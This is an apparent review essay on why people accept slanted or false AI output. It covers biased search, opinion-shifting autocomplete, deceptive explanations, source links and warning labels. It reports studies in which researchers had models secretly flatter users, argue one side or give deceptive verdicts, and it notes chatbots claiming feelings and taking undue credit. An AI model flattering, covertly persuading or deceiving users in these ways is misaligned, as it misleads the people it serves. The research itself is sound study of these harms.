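People generally don't seem to notice when search results are slanted. In one study, participants wrote a search term about a food they had chosen, but a custom search engine secretly looked up either the food's health benefits or its health risks. Those who saw benefits rated the food as healthier (4.30 compared with 3.62), yet both groups found their results about equally useful and relevant.

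People's reports of their motives can't settle whether this is self-deception, because on Mele's account a wish can bias someone without his knowing it. Leung and Urminsky's last experiments are a better test, because someone protecting a cherished belief should ignore or dismiss opposing evidence. Instead, people changed their beliefs more when the researchers altered a search engine or chatbot to provide broader results. Prompting users to correct for a narrow search themselves had only limited success. On topics such as caffeine and whether thinking ability declines with age, people seem to have lacked opposing evidence rather than avoided it, though topics closer to their identity could be different.

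Political searches may be one example. In the weeks after the 2020 US presidential election, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for "Biden won" or "Biden win". Trump had lost, so this comes closer to self-deception than a leaning about coffee does. But search totals for a whole state don't show what any individual believed, or whether they chose the phrase out of hope or an honest expectation.

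Agreement from an AI can also make users more confident without their wanting it to. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose among three diagnoses for fictitious patients and then hear an AI voice agree or disagree. When it agreed, people became more confident and changed their answer only 1.2% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 45.7% of the time, and their average confidence barely changed.

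The researchers call this confirmation bias, but participants abandoned their own diagnosis in nearly half of cases, which is unlikely if they were defending a favourite. It is also reasonable to become more confident when a second adviser agrees, as long as the adviser reached its view independently. The software in this experiment wasn't independent, because it agreed or disagreed by design, but participants couldn't know that. A chatbot may not be independent either if the user has already told it his own diagnosis. Participants weren't judging their own symptoms, so the study couldn't test the effect of hoping for a harmless diagnosis.

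### Writing oneself into an opinion

Autocomplete can influence people while they are still working out what they think. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues. An AI model suggested how to continue, and the researchers had secretly told it to favour one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant completed the sentence by arguing that the death penalty should be outlawed because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment.

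*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some saw suggestions of about 24 words from a slanted AI assistant, which they could accept with the tab key. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing alone, and a third group had no AI. In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the group with no AI. Reading the list had a smaller effect, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole shift.

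In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who used the slanted assistant moved towards its position, while those without it kept their earlier opinions. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". The researchers surveyed participants again soon after they wrote, so it is unknown how long the new opinions lasted.

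About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suspected that the assistant works through self-persuasion. Older psychology experiments had shown that getting people to write in favour of a view can change their own attitude towards it. Dolan lists three possible reasons, and they have different implications for self-deception:

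- **Cognitive dissonance.** People feel uncomfortable when their words and opinions conflict, so they adjust the opinion. This involves a motive, which makes it the closest to self-deception.
- **Self-perception.** People infer what they think from what they have written, much as they might infer it about someone else. If the AI suggested the words, this is honest misattribution.
- **Biased scanning.** Writing for one side brings its arguments to mind, and they are still there when the survey asks for an opinion. This resembles biased search, except that people are searching their own memories.

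The experiments weren't designed to tell these explanations apart, but some of the results fit biased scanning best. Warning users that the assistant was biased made no difference to the shift in their opinions. A warning should make people discount their essays if they infer their opinions from them, but it doesn't remove arguments from memory. The shift also appeared in the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the AI's suggested words.

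People who write with an AI assistant may borrow its ideas even when they don't accept its suggested text. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant. Topics the assistant had raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which used a similar setup with 1,506 people, found that participants' attitudes to social media also moved towards the assistant's.

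Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 writers while showing them replays of their sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, when a writer might otherwise have been thinking about what to say next. Writers judged the suggested idea instead of coming up with their own, and developed it if they agreed with it. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but being able to reject a suggestion didn't give them the ideas they would have had without it.

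None of this clearly meets Mele's definition of self-deception. An opinion about the death penalty isn't straightforwardly false, and the writers had no evident wish to adopt the assistant's view. Their belief that the assistant hadn't influenced them comes closer, because it was false for many of them and most people like to think their opinions are their own. But writers can't observe what they would have thought without the suggestions, so they have little evidence against this belief unless someone warns them. To show self-deception, researchers would have to find that warned writers were more likely to deny the influence the more they valued independence.

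### Are users partly to blame?

Media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for misleading features of a technology that are so ordinary that people stop noticing them. He argues that users take an active part in this deception. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. Typing dots and sympathetic phrases encourage people to respond as they would to a person, and users complete the illusion with their own social expectations.

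Someone who thanks a chatbot while knowing that it is a program is playing along, as a theatre audience does, and believes nothing false. If he is lonely and his wish for the chatbot to care about him leads him to believe that it does, he may be deceiving himself. But in the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the chatbots often implied or claimed that they had feelings, so those users weren't simply imagining a mind behind neutral text.

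In *Dead Cognitions*, Tuor (2026) argues that chatbots also encourage people to take credit for ideas that aren't theirs. A chatbot may work out a conclusion from a user's vague thought and present it as "building on your insight", which Tuor calls "attribution laundering". The essay, which he wrote with Claude, offers no data on how often this happens or whether users believe they deserve the credit. Any who do are accepting a false account of who did the thinking.

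One could object that the idea of banal deception blames users for a design they didn't choose. Narwane and colleagues acknowledge that calling users complicit may seem harsh. It seems especially so in one of their own examples, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent on it and discouraged him from seeking help. Describing a child as a participant in his own deception risks shifting attention from the company that built the product. Narwane and colleagues note that children are less able to resist, and reply that recognising how users contribute to the deception could show them how to regain some control.

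This reply is reasonable if it means only that users' behaviour is one of the causes, since a person who types a slanted question helps produce the slanted answer. But users are to blame only if they could reasonably have known and done better, and most people in these experiments didn't notice the slant.

Users also aren't necessarily the best people to fix the problem. Showing people broader search results changed their beliefs more effectively than asking them to allow for their own narrow searches, and warnings didn't reduce the influence of slanted autocomplete. Individuals may still be able to protect themselves in other ways. According to Science News, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so that he knows the original idea is his. That seems sensible, but his team's experiments didn't test it.

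The novelist's responsibility likewise depends on what he asked. He is responsible for the missing weaknesses if he requested only a list of strengths. But if he asked for an honest opinion and a sycophantic chatbot called the book brilliant, the chatbot misled him, as a friend's insincere praise would have. He begins to deceive himself when he keeps rereading that reply because he likes it and puts away the twelve rejection letters.

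## Do explanations and sources help people reject false output?

Linked or quoted sources help people reject some false answers, mostly when people read the sources. Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an answer, whether it is right or wrong, unless the explanation contains a mistake that is easy to see.

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers. Readers may reject an answer if they notice that the reasons are bad. But the reasons may also make a wrong answer more convincing, especially since people tend to take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy.

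A chatbot's explanation normally gives reasons for its answer, and may not describe how the model reached it. Users don't always realise this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and nine took its explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers.

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, even though it correctly identified about 90% of the false headlines. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain. The experiment could not show whether the verdicts or the reasoning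 caused these effects, but later experiments have tested verdicts, explanations and evidence separately.

### Reasons to believe a false headline

In a preregistered experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, and participants could revise theirs. Some verdicts were honest, while others called a true headline false or a false one true. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either the verdicts alone or verdicts with an explanation by GPT-3, an old OpenAI model. This produced 11,780 judgments, and the regression results in the paper's appendix give these averages:

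| Average belief in the headline, from 1 to 5 | Verdict alone | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI called it false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, AI called it true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, AI called it true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, AI called it false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

The verdict did most of the damage. Compared with an honest verdict, a deceptive one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction in both cases. (The paper's text gives 0.32 and 0.72 points. The first figure also counts the small benefit of honest explanations, and the second adds together the results for true and false headlines.)

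The extra quarter of a point was enough to reverse people's judgment. When the AI gave only deceptive verdicts, people still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but when it also explained those verdicts, they found the false ones more believable.

The effect may depend on the material. In a version with trivia statements and 610 participants, reported in the appendix, explanations did not significantly change the effect of deception.

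Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people changed their ratings by about 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. This difference doesn't show that deceptive explanations are more convincing in themselves. Many people probably favored the correct answer already, so an honest explanation would have matched their view and given them little reason to change their ratings.

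Some of the explanations were logically invalid, so they would not have established the verdict even if they were entirely true. For example, "vaccine factories use electricity" is true but does not show that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed it about 0.23 points less if the explanation was invalid. (The paper's text gives 0.35, which also counts the weaker effect of invalid explanations when the AI was honest.) For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest teaching people to spot bad logic, which may be worth trying. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe in the first place.

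Few personal traits protected people from deceptive feedback. People who scored well on puzzles like Shaw and Nave's were no less affected by it. Skill at such puzzles helps people reject a wrong solution, but nobody can work out from a headline alone whether an event happened. People who trusted the AI less were less affected by its deceptive verdicts, but adding an explanation affected them about as much as it affected everyone else. People who said they knew more about a topic were, if anything, more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. These comparisons were exploratory, and participants rated their own knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so some may have felt knowledgeable because of what the AI had just told them.

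### Links to sources

Danry and colleagues' participants had nothing to check the explanations against. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources help. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question first and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

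| What came with the answer | People who accepted it when it was correct | People who accepted it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept answers whether they were right or wrong, while links made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

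Like Shaw and Nave's follow rates, the figures for wrong answers overstate how many people the AI fooled, because the researchers in this study picked questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

Links alone were best for catching errors, but they were not always best overall. Compared with links and an explanation together, links alone saved 8.7 wrong answers in every 100 that Theta got wrong, but lost 6.5 right answers in every 100 that it got right. If *p* is the share of questions that the AI gets right, links alone give better results when

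8.7(1 − *p*) > 6.5*p*,

which means when *p* is below about 57%. Most chatbots are right more often than that on most everyday questions. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, including explanations would raise the total number of right answers while leaving people more exposed to the remaining errors.

Most people (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and people clicked on at least one in 26% of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still missed nearly two-thirds of the questions, though they got more right (37.0%) than those who had links but ignored them (24.2%). People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with.

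Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that their own explanations refuted, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. The gap suggests that some readers noticed the contradictions, but only three questions had them, and those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

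### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

A source is less useful when the relevant part takes a long time to find. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared ways to shorten the search. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong. Participants received the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, or an explanation written by an LLM.

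| | Full article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong details rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Correct details accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Average time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |

The first two rows follow from the overall accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report. Subtracting the share of details that people accepted from the share they judged correctly leaves wrong details rejected minus wrong details accepted. If *e* is the share of wrong details that people rejected, this difference is

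0.3*e* − 0.3(1 − *e*) = 0.3(2*e* − 1).

With LLM explanations, people judged 80.8% of the details correctly and accepted 86.5%. The difference is −5.7 points, so *e* is about 41%.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, at 85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%. People with explanations missed most of the errors but accepted almost every correct detail, which offset the effect on their overall accuracy. Measuring only overall accuracy could have made the explanations look harmless. For someone compiling a medical or legal dataset, missing an error is usually worse than checking a correct entry twice.

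Explanations had the worst effect on answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. People judged these answers less accurately with an explanation than with the full article. For simple facts such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. The paragraphs also seemed less useful than the full article for the combined answers, perhaps because three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on, though that difference could be chance.

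The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. The researchers instructed the LLM to justify whatever answer it received, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, which gave participants reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check. Participants also could not see the article, so the experiment shows what happens when an explanation replaces the evidence.

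In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people each assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with two evidence documents they could open on the same page. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
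|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Evidence documents opened: all of them | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts. Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant parts. Some participants said they caught mistakes in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents.

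Every group had the evidence, so the study cannot show whether the evidence caused the low use of wrong verdicts. Caution may also have been unusually easy, because people could choose "Do more research" without having to do any.

People looked at the evidence far more than Kim and colleagues' participants did. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They could open the documents with one click and without leaving the website, which probably helped. The fact-checking task may also have encouraged more care.

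### When is an explanation worth checking?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest a way to reconcile these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh whether checking is worthwhile, as described earlier, though not necessarily consciously, and that an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking sufficiently easier. They point out that in many previous experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

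Suppose a reader thinks an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that an error would waste 100 minutes. Not checking would then waste 10 minutes on average. If the only way to check is to read a report for 20 minutes, it makes sense to skip it. But if the chatbot quotes the relevant passage and gives its page number, checking might take two minutes and be well worth doing.

Suppose the chatbot adds a fluent paragraph supporting its answer but doesn't show the reader where to check it. Checking still takes 20 minutes, so the reader still skips it. The paragraph may also convince the reader that the chance of error is only 1%. The expected loss from not checking then falls to one minute, so even a two-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. An explanation can therefore discourage checking, just as a good track record does.

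Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted a path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

In small mazes, highlighting the path did not change how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers had predicted this because small mazes were already easy to solve. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following a line is much easier than solving the maze. The researchers had also expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one.

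They then made the explanations harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people accepted more wrong suggestions with the directions, about as many as with no explanation.

The researchers also tried making mistakes obvious by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in this group accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small and the researchers had not preregistered the study, so the true rate may not be zero. But the result fits their argument that people don't follow a machine when they know it is wrong.

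In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the fifth, people gave up more pay to get a highlighted path than to get written directions, which suggests that they valued explanations for saving them effort.

### Does this account fit the other experiments?

This fits Irons and colleagues' results well. People checked faster with the three paragraphs than with the whole article, and caught errors about as well. Participants judged even faster with the LLM explanation, but it didn't make checking easier because they had no article to compare it with. Faster judgments are therefore poor evidence that an explanation is helping people check.

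Warren and colleagues' results also fit this account. Their participants could already open the evidence with one click, so an explanation could save them little effort. If the account is right, the effect should be larger when the documents are long or hard to find, but the experiment did not vary this.

The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment made checking easier and reduced acceptance of wrong answers, as the account predicts. The low click rate also fits the account, because participants received a flat $3.75 however many questions they got right and so had little to gain from reading three web pages.

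But easier checking cannot explain why explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers in that experiment, or why they made Danry and colleagues' participants believe false headlines more. If the explanations had only failed to make checking easier, they should have made no difference. They must have lowered the chance of error that readers perceived, as in the other half of the numerical example. DeVerna and colleagues' results may have a similar cause, since a fact-check can change what people believe without giving them an easy way to test it.

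The effect of logically invalid explanations fits better. Readers can spot bad logic without looking anything up, so checking takes little effort. The same should be true of Theta's contradictions, yet people usually accepted those answers. Perhaps they did not read closely, or did not do the division. The contradiction was easy to check, but only for readers who noticed a reason to check it. In the maze study, a colour change made the mistake visible without any searching, which may be why it worked so much better.

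One could object that the account can explain any result after the fact. If an explanation reduces overreliance, it must have made checking easier, and if it increases overreliance, it must have made the answer seem more likely to be right. To avoid this circularity, researchers would have to measure the two effects separately, for example by timing how long people take to verify an answer when told to, and by asking how likely they think it is to be wrong before they decide whether to check. The maze studies are the strongest evidence because the researchers varied the effort and the reward themselves and predicted most of the results in advance.

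Mazes are also an unusually favourable case, because a complete path to the exit proves that the answer is right and a path through a wall proves that the explanation is wrong. Readers can rarely verify a paragraph about vaccines or court cases from the text alone. They have to know whether the facts in it are true, so these explanations need good sources.

The experiments on links, passages and documents mostly used genuine, relevant sources. Kim and colleagues' links led to real pages on the topic, and Irons and colleagues took their paragraphs from the article the AI was meant to describe. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims. Someone who opens such a link may discover the problem, but most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, and the links still seemed to reassure people. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation,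 adding links raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Warren and colleagues' participants, who could not see where the evidence came from, sometimes judged it by whether it contained statistics, which are also easy to invent.

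## Do warnings and labels protect people?

The most common warnings, that something is AI or that AI can make mistakes, have had little effect on whether people accept false output. Warnings that a chatbot flatters its users have made people trust it slightly less without clearly changing its influence on them. Labels that identify a particular item as false reduce its influence but don't remove it. Telling people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them has worked better than the other general warnings, and weakened political persuasion in two experiments.

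A warning is most useful if it leads people to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting right ones. Suppose that 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are right, and a general warning makes a user reject a fifth of all the answers at random. She would avoid about 2 of the 10 errors but also reject about 18 right answers. If a fact-checker instead marked 8 of the errors and, by mistake, 2 right answers, she could reject only the marked answers and avoid more errors while losing fewer right answers. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a general warning has to prompt people to check answers, since doubt alone doesn't tell them which ones are wrong.

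### "This chatbot is AI"

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. They randomly assigned people to see either no banner above the chat or one of three banners, the plainest of which read "This chatbot is AI, not human".

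That banner had no detectable effect on how people rated the chatbot, how strongly they felt they were in the right, or how willing they were to make amends. Most of them probably already knew they were talking to an AI, just as nearly everyone who talked to Jones and colleagues' unlabelled LLM did.

People have more trouble recognising AI writing in an article or a post, so a label can at least give them new information. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people were only 59% accurate at detecting AI-generated misinformation about the war in Ukraine.

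But knowing that AI wrote something doesn't tell a reader whether it is true. Spearing and colleagues also cite studies in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether or not the headlines were true. According to Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise found that labelling online content as AI-generated reduced belief in it but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* reports as its main result that people still believed the labelled messages.

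The Debrief's *New Research Finds AI Labels Can Backfire, Making Misinformation Seem More Credible* describes an experiment in which a label stating that content was "detected as being generated by AI" made accurate posts less credible and false ones more credible. The 433 participants rated eight posts about food safety and health, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the Chinese platform Sina Weibo. Some of the posts were accurate and others repeated common rumours.

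The researchers suggest that the label made bare factual claims seem more reliable because people assume machines are objective, and made accurate explanations seem less credible because readers would have preferred a human expert. This requires the same label to work in two opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that it made people less sure of their judgment. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that a pilot group found credible and false posts that the group mostly did not find credible, so less confident people would have rated both closer to the middle of the scale. On either explanation, the label made it harder to tell true posts from false ones.

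### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested OpenAI's disclaimer on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

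The students were already unusually resistant to the advice. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, half the average in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning couldn't reduce it much further. The trial is also too small to rule out a useful effect, since its results are compatible with the warning roughly halving or doubling the rate of switching. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who switched had not necessarily been fooled.

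Spearing and colleagues tested the same disclaimer. In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a misleading one that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some saw the disclaimer after the misleading article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and present false claims. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with statements that the misleading article supported.

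The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article containing invented experts and statistics. The passage about AI was longer than in the first experiment and described how AI can fabricate such evidence. Some people also read a correction after the article. It said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised criticisms of the theory.

The researchers' test statistics show how much of the article's influence remained in each group. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between them in standard deviations is approximately

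*d* ≈ √(2*F* ÷ *n*),

where *F* is the statistic reported for that comparison. In the second experiment, people who read the misleading article without a warning differed from those who read the neutral one by *F* = 37.51. Each group had about 103 people, so *d* is about 0.85.

| Influence of the AI article, in standard deviations | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.64 | 0.85 |
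| "ChatGPT can make mistakes" after the article | 0.58 | – |
| Passage on why AI misleads, before the article | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Correction after the article | – | 0.48 |
| Passage before and correction after | – | 0.20 |

The disclaimer made almost no difference. The passage about AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in both experiments, but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence in either. The correction did reduce it, and reduced it more when combined with the passage. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence. They may be right, but the remaining 0.20 could also be a small effect that groups of this size can't detect.

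They suggest that the passage left people suspicious, but that people didn't know enough about economics to find the flaws. However, the difference in effect between the passage and the correction in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance, so the main evidence for correcting content rather than discrediting the source is the benefit of adding the correction.

Politics can also affect how people respond to a disclaimer. Spearing and colleagues describe research by Kreps and others in which a warning about misleading AI content made Democrats doubt a story that suited their politics but not one that didn't. Republicans who saw the warning doubted only the story that didn't suit their politics.

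Telling people where a particular system goes wrong may be more useful than a general warning. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI tended to fail, and this helped them catch its errors in three tasks. Such descriptions give people a reason to check some answers more closely than others, but someone has to study the system's mistakes first.

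### "This chatbot may flatter you"

The other two banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested were about flattery. The first warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The second added that this behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

| Difference from no banner, in standard deviations | AI, not human | Flattery | Flattery and its harms |
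|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Thought it objective | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likely to use it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Felt in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willing to make amends | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

Both banners about flattery slightly lowered people's opinion of the chatbot. None of the banners significantly changed how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to take steps such as apologising. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels can change how people see an AI without reducing its influence, and may therefore give a false sense of protection.

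The results support a weaker conclusion. The fall in trust in the chatbot's performance (0.11) was statistically significant and the fall in feeling in the right (0.09) was not, but the two are almost the same size. The researchers had also decided in advance to count a banner as ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15, the smallest effect they wanted to detect. For feeling in the right, the data are consistent with a benefit of up to 0.19 from the shorter flattery banner and 0.20 from the longer one, so by that standard it is still an open question whether either banner helps. For willingness to make amends, the data rule out a benefit of 0.15 for the longer banner but not for the shorter one. Any effect the experiment missed would still be small.

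The flattery may also have had little effect for the banners to undo. The experiment couldn't measure that effect because everyone talked to the flattering chatbot, but the earlier comparison with a neutral chatbot suggests that a single flattering conversation barely changes such judgments.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for the banners' weak effect. The first is that people may use a warning when they consciously evaluate the chatbot, while flattery works by making them feel understood and cared for. The banners didn't change how understood people felt, which fits this explanation. The researchers also cite an older study in which flattery between humans influenced people who recognised it as insincere. The second explanation is that people may accept that flattery works but assume it works on others. The third is that a label may make people think they understand the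 system, which led users to rely more on AI advice in other research. But if that had been a strong influence here, people who saw the flattery banners should have felt more in the right, and they felt slightly less so.

A general warning about flattery also leaves people unable to tell whether a particular reply is flattery. Someone who thinks he handled a quarrel well can accept that the chatbot sometimes agrees with people who are wrong and still conclude that it is right to agree with him this time. Chandra and colleagues' informed users had the same difficulty when the flattery was moderate.

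### "This AI may be trying to persuade you"

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a general warning reduced an AI's influence. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to change their views. Some first read a warning that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

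In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with 1,992 people, and the warning reduced the AI's effect by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each of 1,216 people. The same warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Another group was also told which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference (3.5 points).

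Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% across both experiments, but this figure is less certain than it looks. It is an average of percentages from 32 comparisons. When they averaged the effects in points instead, warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4-point average is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 16.3.

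However, these percentages may understate the share of real persuasion that the warning blocked. The AI argued against each person's starting view unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, even if nothing has persuaded them. That shift would have looked like persuasion here, and no warning could have prevented it.

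The contrast with flattery may depend on which belief the warning gives people a reason to doubt. Orchinik and Rand's participants mostly heard arguments against their own views, so the warning gave them a reason to keep those views. A flattery warning gives people a reason to doubt their own views, which may be much less welcome. The subject alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) also studied political discussions and found that warning labels didn't stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. Researchers could test whether the belief in question matters by giving Orchinik and Rand's warning to people whose views the AI supports.

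It would not explain every failure, however. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a slanted writing assistant that often suggested arguments its users disagreed with, and warnings didn't reduce its influence. Perhaps people can stay skeptical of an argument when a chatbot makes it, but not when they are writing it into their own essay.

Orchinik and Rand's warning didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI. The passage in Spearing and colleagues' experiments did lower trust, but it didn't significantly reduce the AI's influence. A warning's effect on trust is therefore poor evidence of whether it protected anyone.

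It is also unclear whether the persuasion warning makes people more discerning or just harder to persuade. Both experiments dealt with contested political questions, so they couldn't show whether people would resist good arguments as well as bad ones. If the warning reduces persuasion just as much when an AI is correcting a false conspiracy theory, some people could keep false beliefs they would otherwise have dropped.

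### "This video is fake"

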